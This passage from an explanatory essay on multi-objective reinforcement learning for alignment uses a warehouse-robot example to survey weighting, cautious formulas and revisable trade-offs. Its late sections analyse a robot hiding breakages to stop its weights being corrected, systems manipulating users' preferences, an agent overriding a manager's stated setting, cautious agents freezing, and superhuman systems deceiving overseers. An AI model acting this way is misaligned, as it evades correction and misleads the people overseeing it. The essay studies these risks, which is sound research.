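| B | 0.60, 0.73 | 1.33 | 0.60 | 0.50, 0.92 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| E | 0.20, 0.84 | 1.04 | 0.20 | 0.17, 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.17 |
| F | – | – | – | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

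Both rules now select A, although the weights are unchanged, because A's 12 breakages look moderate next to F's 40. Equal weights previously treated 50 deliveries as equal to 11 breakages, or *k* = 4.5. With F included, they treat 60 deliveries as equal to 39 breakages, or *k* = 1.5. The warehouse loses 20 points per shift by switching from B to A. Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting had the same weakness, since adding an action that would harm 300 people changed the agent's choice among the other actions.

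Maximin doesn't protect against this error, because its caution applies to the grades and the error is in how the warehouse calculates them. Smith and colleagues suggest instead scaling each objective so that its average distance from zero is 1. They haven't tested this, and it would also depend on the list. Adding F to the list raises the average number of breakages from 5 to 12 per shift, so each breakage would count for less than half as much.

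The warehouse can avoid this problem by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, for example by setting the worst end at 12 breakages because the insurer refuses to cover more. Including F then changes nothing for the other policies. But somebody has to choose those ends, and they act as weights on the objectives.

### Language models that have to balance objectives

More recently, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) applied the idea to language models. In *BioBlue*, they tested whether models keep several objectives in balance over 100 steps when the feedback itself follows a cautious formula. They ran each task ten times on each of two small, now old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

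In one task, the model divides up to ten units per step between two stockpiles. The reward for each stockpile grows with the logarithm of its size, and there is a penalty when the stockpiles are unequal. The model receives each reward separately. Both models tended to drift towards building up one stockpile and neglecting the other. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, but from the eleventh step it put everything into the first stockpile, finishing with 1,076 units there and 154 in the other. By the stated formula, its harvests earned about 254 points, compared with 337 for ending with equal stockpiles. At the last step, the imbalance penalty was 460 points and the harvest reward was less than one.

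In another task, the models had to keep two independent quantities near a target of 100, and too much was as bad as too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing one quantity in ever larger steps until it was nearly 11,000 above the target. Both models mostly succeeded when they controlled only one quantity, so they apparently understood the idea of a target. Adding a sentence about the benefits of balance to the instructions improved results in the stockpile task but didn't eliminate the failures.

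Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these examples to illustrate types of failure and don't report how often each occurred. In these tasks the balanced actions also earned the most reward, so the failures came from the models not maximizing the reward, not from the formula. A designer who describes a cautious trade-off to a model can therefore still get reckless behaviour. One explanation the researchers consider is that developers train models on plain sums of rewards, under which it is often best to pursue one objective fully and ignore the others. They suggest training models on formulas with diminishing returns, but they haven't tested this.

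*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, a related essay, argues for objectives with a target range, where too much is harmful as well as too little. SFELLA has no upper limit of this kind. If the warehouse's shelves should be between 60 and 80 percent full, a formula that always rewards fuller shelves is wrong, whatever the shape of its curve.

Yuan and colleagues' method for language models also works somewhat like a soft maximin, because it raises the weight of a reward whose average falls behind the others. On a set of questions that require cited sources, it raised correctness from 58.8 under fixed equal weights to 63.9, and citation quality from 82.8 to about 90.

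On the mathematics problems, whether the method improved the results depends on how one combines the three scores. The lowest score rose from 37.5 to 60.7, but the plain average fell from 75.4 to 66.8. Most users would presumably prefer more correct answers, but that is a judgement about relative importance, which the method doesn't supply. Yuan and colleagues also assume that all the rewards are already on comparable scales, and they let designers enter their own starting priorities.

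### When caution stops the agent

A cautious agent may judge every useful action too risky and do nothing, which Smith and colleagues call decision paralysis. This happened with the threshold method in BreakableBottles. An agent that had picked up two bottles couldn't put one down, and every step towards the destination might break one, so it stayed where it was. In some repetitions, its progress on the task stalled at around 2,000 practice runs and caught up with SFELLA's only after about 4,000. The agent recovered because it gradually stopped trying random actions and so stopped getting into that position.

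The warehouse robot could also stop working. If it is allowed to stand still and the cap is half a breakage per shift, only standing still meets the cap. SFELLA can also make the robot stop, even at the correct exchange rate. In the second row of the earlier table, B scores −0.11 and standing still scores 0. If C and E became unavailable, the robot would stand still, although B is worth 60 points per shift to the warehouse.

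More objectives make paralysis more likely. Suppose each action has a 5 percent chance of harming any given objective, independently of the others. With two objectives, about 90 percent of actions harm neither, but with 50, only about 8 percent harm none. Smith and colleagues expect that with dozens of objectives, a strict maximin agent would do nothing most of the time, and they offer the soft version partly as a remedy. SFELLA lets large gains outweigh small losses, but an agent using it can still freeze if the losses are large or the units are small.

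Sometimes stopping is the right response. Smith and colleagues write that paralysis might be "a feature rather than a bug", since it can show when an agent should consult a person. In the journal version, they propose that the agent ask for help when the cautious formula rejects an action that a plain sum would choose and no other usable plan exists. In the example above, the plain sum gives B 60 points and SFELLA rejects it, so the robot would ask the manager. The manager would then learn that the formula was too strict and could correct it more easily. This works only if somebody is available to answer and the robot can wait without causing harm, for example by blocking a fire exit.

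### Are errors cheaper under a cautious formula?

The robot also illustrates the best case for caution. Suppose the designers use the zero point of 70 deliveries and 5 breakages and keep one unit at 20 deliveries, but don't know how many breakages should equal one unit. A weighted sum selects B only if the exchange rate they choose is between 2.5 and 10, while SFELLA selects B at any rate above about 1.1. With SFELLA, designers who set the rate at 2 or 50 when it should be 5 would still get the right policy.

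This protection comes mostly from the targets. B is the only policy that meets both, so every other policy misses at least one. Designers who set the second target at 3 breakages instead of 5 would get E at a rate of 20. Caution is therefore most useful when people know roughly what is acceptable on each objective but not how the objectives compare. It then reduces what they have to specify and makes some of their errors harmless. When they don't have a good idea of what is acceptable, setting targets adds another possible source of error.

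A cautious formula also strengthens the effect of a mistaken safety objective. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) found that penalties for side effects can give an agent a reason to prevent all irreversible changes, including those that other agents make. The paper traces some of these incentives to the baseline, which is the state of the world that the penalty compares with the actual one, and others to how the penalty measures the difference.

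Suppose the warehouse robot's damage score compares the stock with its condition that morning and counts every opened box as broken. The staff open boxes all day, so the robot could improve its score by blocking their way. Under a weighted sum, the deliveries it would miss might outweigh that improvement. Under SFELLA, a rise in apparent damage from one unit to three raises the penalty from 1.7 to 19, and it would take millions of extra deliveries to make up the difference. The steep penalty that stops the robot from accepting real damage in exchange for more deliveries also applies when the damage is only a measurement error.

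## Reply four: keep the trade-offs open to revision

The first three replies are ways to find a good policy before the robot starts work. The fourth is a way to correct bad choices quickly, since some will get through. The first choice of weights matters less if people can see its results and quickly change it. For example, a manager who starts with *k* = 1 sees twelve breakages in the report on the first shift and sets *k* to 5 for the next shift. The manager may get it wrong again, but each mistake lasts only until somebody notices and corrects it.

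### Two things a single score can't offer

Byrnes described to Smith and colleagues two benefits of keeping objectives separate. He thinks no single objective function can provide either, even one built from many parts.

One is transparency, because a person can inspect the vector of values. Byrnes would give the vector thousands of entries or more, perhaps one for every word in the dictionary. The other is control in real time, because a person can change the formula while the agent is running. He believes brains work this way. A plan that involves eating gains points when someone is hungry and loses them when they are nauseous. The prediction that the plan leads to food stays the same, and only the weight on it changes.

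Each benefit is less useful without the other. A manager who sees the twelve breakages but can't change the formula has to stop the robot or put up with the damage. If the manager can change the formula but sees only a total of 88 points, they don't know what to change.

### The review-and-adjust cycle

In their reply to *Reward is Enough*, Vamplew and colleagues argue that nobody should expect people to specify an AI system's rewards correctly in one go, and that priorities change anyway. They recommend a cycle that Hayes and colleagues had also described:

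1. The agent learns a set of policies, each of which is best under some utility function.
2. Someone selects a policy, and the agent runs it.
3. An overseer reviews the results, along with the agent's explanation of the choice. Incidents can trigger a review, but reviews also take place at regular intervals.
4. The overseer changes the utility function, the set of policies or the list of objectives, and the cycle continues.

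Some of these changes are faster than others. Switching from A to B takes a moment because the robot has already learned both. But if the manager adds keeping fire exits clear as an objective after an incident, the stored policies have no scores for it. Engineers have to test them again, and if every policy blocks the exits, the robot has to learn a new one.

Vamplew and colleagues also consider situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The system recognizes it as an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. If the system detects that it is too uncertain about the right trade-off, it can ask a responsible person, or shut down safely if it can't reach one. But if the parrot flies into the production line, there may be no time for either, and the system has to act and then report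 what it did, so that people can decide whether they would have wanted it.

In the second case, the trade-off already built into the system determines what happens to the parrot. The review can only improve the response to the next parrot. Revision therefore doesn't remove the need for a reasonable first specification, especially for decisions that come too fast for a person.

### How an agent changes its trade-off without retraining

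With a stored set of policies, the robot needs only arithmetic to adapt to a new exchange rate. If the manager raises *k* from 5 to 12, A scores −44, B 32, C 38 and E 26.4, so the robot switches to C.

The alternative is a single neural network that takes both the weights and the agent's observations as input, so it behaves differently when the weights change. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed an early version for tasks with complex inputs such as images. Their network predicts a separate value for each objective. A network that trains only on the current weights tends to forget what it learned about earlier ones, so they trained theirs on each piece of experience twice, once with the current weights and once with past weights.

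They compared both approaches in a simulated mining task. The agent steers a cart to a mine, digs up two kinds of ore and sells them at its base, using fuel on the way. The weights are prices, so when they change, the best choice can become a different trip or staying at the base. In one test, prices jumped to new random values every 50,000 steps. In the other, they drifted constantly, reaching a new random target every ten rounds. The table gives the average regret per round, measured at the current prices. All three methods used a memory that kept a varied sample of past experience.

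| Method | Jumps: whole run | Jumps: last 250,000 steps | Drift: whole run | Drift: last 250,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, always retraining for the current weights | 0.285 | 0.207 | 0.430 | 0.319 |
| A growing set of stored networks | 0.191 | 0.063 | 0.746 | 0.709 |
| One network with the weights as input | 0.180 | 0.068 | 0.219 | 0.064 |

The method in the first row most resembles a single-objective agent that engineers retrain after every change. It had to relearn its task after each jump, and under drift it settled on one policy for all prices. Storing networks worked well for rare jumps but failed under drift, because no network had time to learn before the prices changed again. But the agents in this experiment learned while they worked. A warehouse that trains and tests its policies beforehand would avoid that failure.

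Another of their comparisons suggests that the separate scores themselves help. Two further networks took the weights as input and trained on past weights chosen at random. One predicted a value for each objective, and the other predicted only the weighted total. The first had 29 percent less regret when the weights jumped and 33 percent less when they drifted, although other training details may explain part of the gap.

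### Robots and games with adjustable weights

More recently, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*, trained one policy for a four-legged robot with adjustable weights on three objectives: following commands, staying stable and saving energy. On the real robot, changing only the weights from a balanced setting reduced energy use by up to 30.4 percent, position error by up to 38.7 percent and the largest tilt of the body by up to 59 percent. They kept the weights fixed during each run, so the results don't show how well the robot copes when the weights change while it is walking.

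*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) covers that case for a humanoid robot. The researchers switched the weight on forward speed twice in each trial, and the robot changed its behaviour smoothly, without becoming unstable or suddenly performing worse.

These results are evidence against the sweeping claim in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) that existing multi-objective methods "break when preference weights shift online". But that paper is about software that manages teams of people and AI agents, and nobody has shown that results from walking robots apply there.

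Operators can't revise everything. Mousa and colleagues kept the weights on posture, foot contact and similar requirements fixed, because a robot must meet them to walk at all. In difficult simulated conditions their robot fell in 6 percent of runs, while alternative designs fell in up to 21.8 percent. That is a good reason to limit the controls, but the limit means engineers still decide which trade-offs other people may change.

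### When the controls don't work as labelled

Changing a weight is useful only if behaviour changes in the intended direction. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tested this in three computer games. They ran agents at 30 settings and calculated the rank correlation between the weight on each objective and the agent's score on it. A correlation of 1 means a higher weight always brings a higher score, and −1 means it always brings a lower one.

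In Tetris, the correlations between an objective's weight and the score on it were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.70. When the researchers changed the weights halfway through a game of about a minute, so that only rotating pieces counted, the agent soon rotated them much more often. In a battle game, the weight on one objective had almost no effect on its score (0.06). In Snake, raising the weight on one objective tended to lower the score on it (−0.66).

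Common measures of quality can miss such faults. Expected utility, for example, assumes that the agent always runs its best policy for the given weights. An agent that ignored the weights ranked first by this measure in two of the three games.

The training method can cause faults. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a technique that replaces the weights an agent was given with the trade-off it achieved. Early in training, a simulated hopping robot falls over within a few dozen steps, so its attempts all achieve much the same trade-off. The network then trains on a narrow cluster of weights instead of the full range that users may ask for.

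A control can also be too sensitive, as when raising *k* from 2.4 to 2.6 switches the warehouse from A to B. Kubo and colleagues prove that with a smoothed form of Tchebycheff scalarization, small changes in the weights produce only small changes in the results, provided the problem is finite, the agent may randomize and no weight comes too close to zero. With very little smoothing, the same change in *k* would move the robot from running A on about 33 percent of shifts to 30 percent, with B on the rest, and average breakages would fall from 6.6 to 6.4. Gradual changes like this make it safer for a manager to experiment.

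The manager must also be able to tell whether a change helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to this question than to how agents learn from feedback. Chance makes the question harder to answer. Suppose breakages happen independently, and a new setting reduces the average from four per shift to three. The first shift under the new setting has only a 57 percent chance of having fewer breakages than the last shift under the old one. A manager who reacts to every report may therefore undo a good change.

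### Software that revises the weights

People may not have time to review an agent's work, so some researchers want software to do it. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that watches a person's reaction after each action. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologizes, updates its model of what they want and switches to another stored policy.

Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, develop this into a general proposal, without experiments. The agent would treat facial expressions and sounds as feedback, so that users wouldn't have to answer questions. One formula they suggest for adjusting the preference on objective *i* is

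Δᵢ = αᵢ · ζ · (observed scoreᵢ − ideal scoreᵢ) − τᵢ

where ζ is the strength of the reaction, αᵢ is the sensitivity of the adjustment and τᵢ is a threshold for acting on it. Users have less to specify, but the system has more. With two objectives, someone or some learning procedure has to supply two sensitivities, two thresholds and two ideal scores, where a weighted sum needs one exchange rate. The agent also has to work out what the reaction was about. A frown may concern the broken mug, the slow delivery or a message on the user's phone.

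Other systems adjust the weights without human input. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second network sets the weights for a walking robot whose basic policy no longer changes. Training penalizes this network for abrupt changes to the weights, and it updates them less often than the robot chooses its movements, because rapid switching could make the robot unstable.

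Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, start from the problem that the weights an agent receives may be out of date, noisy or delayed. Their agent estimates the current weights from recent events and blends the estimate with the stated weights:

weights used = (1 − α) × stated weights + α × estimated weights

The number α is larger when the agent is more confident in its estimate. In the reported results, this method follows people's priorities and stays within safety limits better than earlier methods when the weights drift.

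The blend can also override a person who meant what they said. Suppose the manager puts 80 percent of the weight on breakages, which makes *k* = 4 and selects B, but the agent estimates 95 percent. With α = 0.9, the agent uses 93.5 percent, which makes *k* about 14 and selects C. This corrects the manager's setting if it is out of date. Otherwise, the robot makes 30 fewer deliveries per shift than it should, and the manager can't fix this by entering the same setting again. Designers can cap α, but they then have to decide how far the agent may depart from its instructions.

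### Speed, and harm that comes too soon

Engineers can revise a single-objective agent too, by rewriting its reward and retraining it. They can also go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did within about a day when GPT-4o became sycophantic. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that some agents could keep their model of how the world works and relearn only the reward. With separate objectives, however, people can see which trade-off went wrong and change it sooner.

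That can still be a large advantage. If the true exchange rate is five, running A instead of B loses 20 points per shift. A warehouse that needs ten shifts to retrain its robot loses 200 points after noticing the mistake, while one that can change a setting before the next shift loses no more points.

Speed doesn't help once irreversible harm has happened. If one of the twelve broken items was medicine that a patient needed that evening, changing *k* the next morning is too late. Harland and colleagues acknowledge that their agent learns from reactions, so it has to do something unwelcome before it can improve, and that correcting its behaviour may not make up for the harm. Each new policy also fits the previous interaction, so it may be "one step behind" the user. They recommend explanations and reparations, and they want designers to predict preferences as well as possible beforehand so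 that agents rarely need to adapt this way.

The case for revision is therefore strongest when individual mistakes are small and frequent. When one mistake could be catastrophic, a threshold or a cautious formula has to limit what the agent can do before the first review.

### An agent that gains by preventing a change

So far, the robot has played no part in the review. But an agent that plans ahead may predict that changing the weights would lower its expected score, and that it can act to prevent the change.

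Suppose the robot plans for two shifts and scores both with its current formula, in which *k* = 1. Today it runs A. Tonight the manager will see the twelve breakages and set *k* to 5, so tomorrow the robot will run B. The robot could spend part of today hiding the broken items, but it would make five fewer deliveries. The manager would then see nothing wrong and leave *k* at 1.

| Plan | Score by the robot's formula (*k* = 1) | True score (*k* = 5) |
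|---|---|---|
| Leave the broken items in view: A today, B tomorrow | 88 + 76 = 164 | 40 + 60 = 100 |
| Hide them: A with five fewer deliveries today, A tomorrow | 83 + 88 = 171 | 35 + 40 = 75 |

By hiding the items, the robot gains 7 points and the warehouse loses 25. The robot gains because the present formula counts tomorrow's switch to B as a loss of 12 points, while preventing the switch loses only 5.

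Designers could credit the robot with 12 points whenever the manager makes this change, which would remove the reason to hide anything. But the credit has to be about right. If it were 30 points, the robot would gain from a change, and might break extra items to provoke one.

A related problem is that agents can gain by modifying themselves. A commenter on the article by Smith and colleagues thinks this is almost trivial to manage if designers can add reward terms based on physical sensors. In the warehouse, a sensor on the settings panel could trigger a large penalty if the robot touched it. That would stop the robot from changing *k* itself but not from hiding the broken items, so designers would have to anticipate each way of gaming the reward.

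The example assumes that the robot counts rewards that come after the review, scores them by today's weights and can affect what the manager does. Mousa and colleagues trained their robot with weights that stayed fixed throughout each run, so its training never rewarded it for influencing the weights. The risk is greater for an agent that plans over long periods and treats its overseers as part of the environment. An agent with a single reward can have the same reason to avoid retraining, so separate objectives don't create the problem, but they don't solve it either.

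### Influencing the people who set the weights

An agent might also change what the people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual formal model so that a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the agent does. The designers then have to decide which version of the person should judge each action.

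Their main example is a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. At first Bob would rate a showing at −100, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later showing at +100. If the system scores every step by what Bob thinks at that moment, three showings earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, more than it would earn by leaving him alone. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though he didn't want this beforehand.

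Letting Bob's initial views decide everything prevents that outcome if he starts out uninterested. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best plan is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he ever loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again at regular intervals may not help, because once the system has shaped his views, he may sincerely ask for more of the same.

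The same thing can happen to an exchange rate. If the warehouse scores each shift by the manager's current *k*, the best available score is 88 at *k* = 1 but only 60 at *k* = 5. A robot that could influence the manager would gain by making breakages seem unimportant. Suppose the formula instead awards *k* points for every breakage below twelve, rather than deducting *k* points for every breakage. This adds 12*k* to every policy's score, so the ranking at each *k* stays the same. But the best score is now 100 at *k* = 1 and 120 at *k* = 5, so the robot would gain by making the manager more worried about breakages. The choice of zero point makes no difference when the weights are fixed, but it can change which way the agent gains by shifting them.

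Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives. A robot that counted only today's score would have no reason to hide the broken items. Carroll and colleagues agree that shorter planning can put some kinds of influence out of reach and leave too little time for others to bring a reward. But it can also make a system miss long-term harms. One that looks only one step ahead may show clickbait, because it doesn't count the trust it will lose later.

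Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which version of a person should count, and find a flaw in each. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so cautious that the agent often does nothing. One of their own proposals lets the agent influence someone only if every version of that person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. The proposal resembles Wang's ensemble, with different versions of one person in place of different sets of weights. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

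Großmann raises the same concern about whole societies. Widespread use of AI might gradually make people more willing to let AI systems act on their own, and they would then judge later systems by the new standard. Reviewers might not notice this shift in any single review, because their own views would have shifted too.

Vamplew and colleagues concede that oversight may fail with systems of superhuman intelligence. Such a system might have reasons to deceive its overseers and be skilled at doing so, or its reasoning might be too complex for people to follow. They argue that people should attempt oversight anyway, and that separate objectives would make such a system more transparent than a single score would. That advantage depends on accurate scores, and a system that can deceive its overseers may also be able to falsify those scores.
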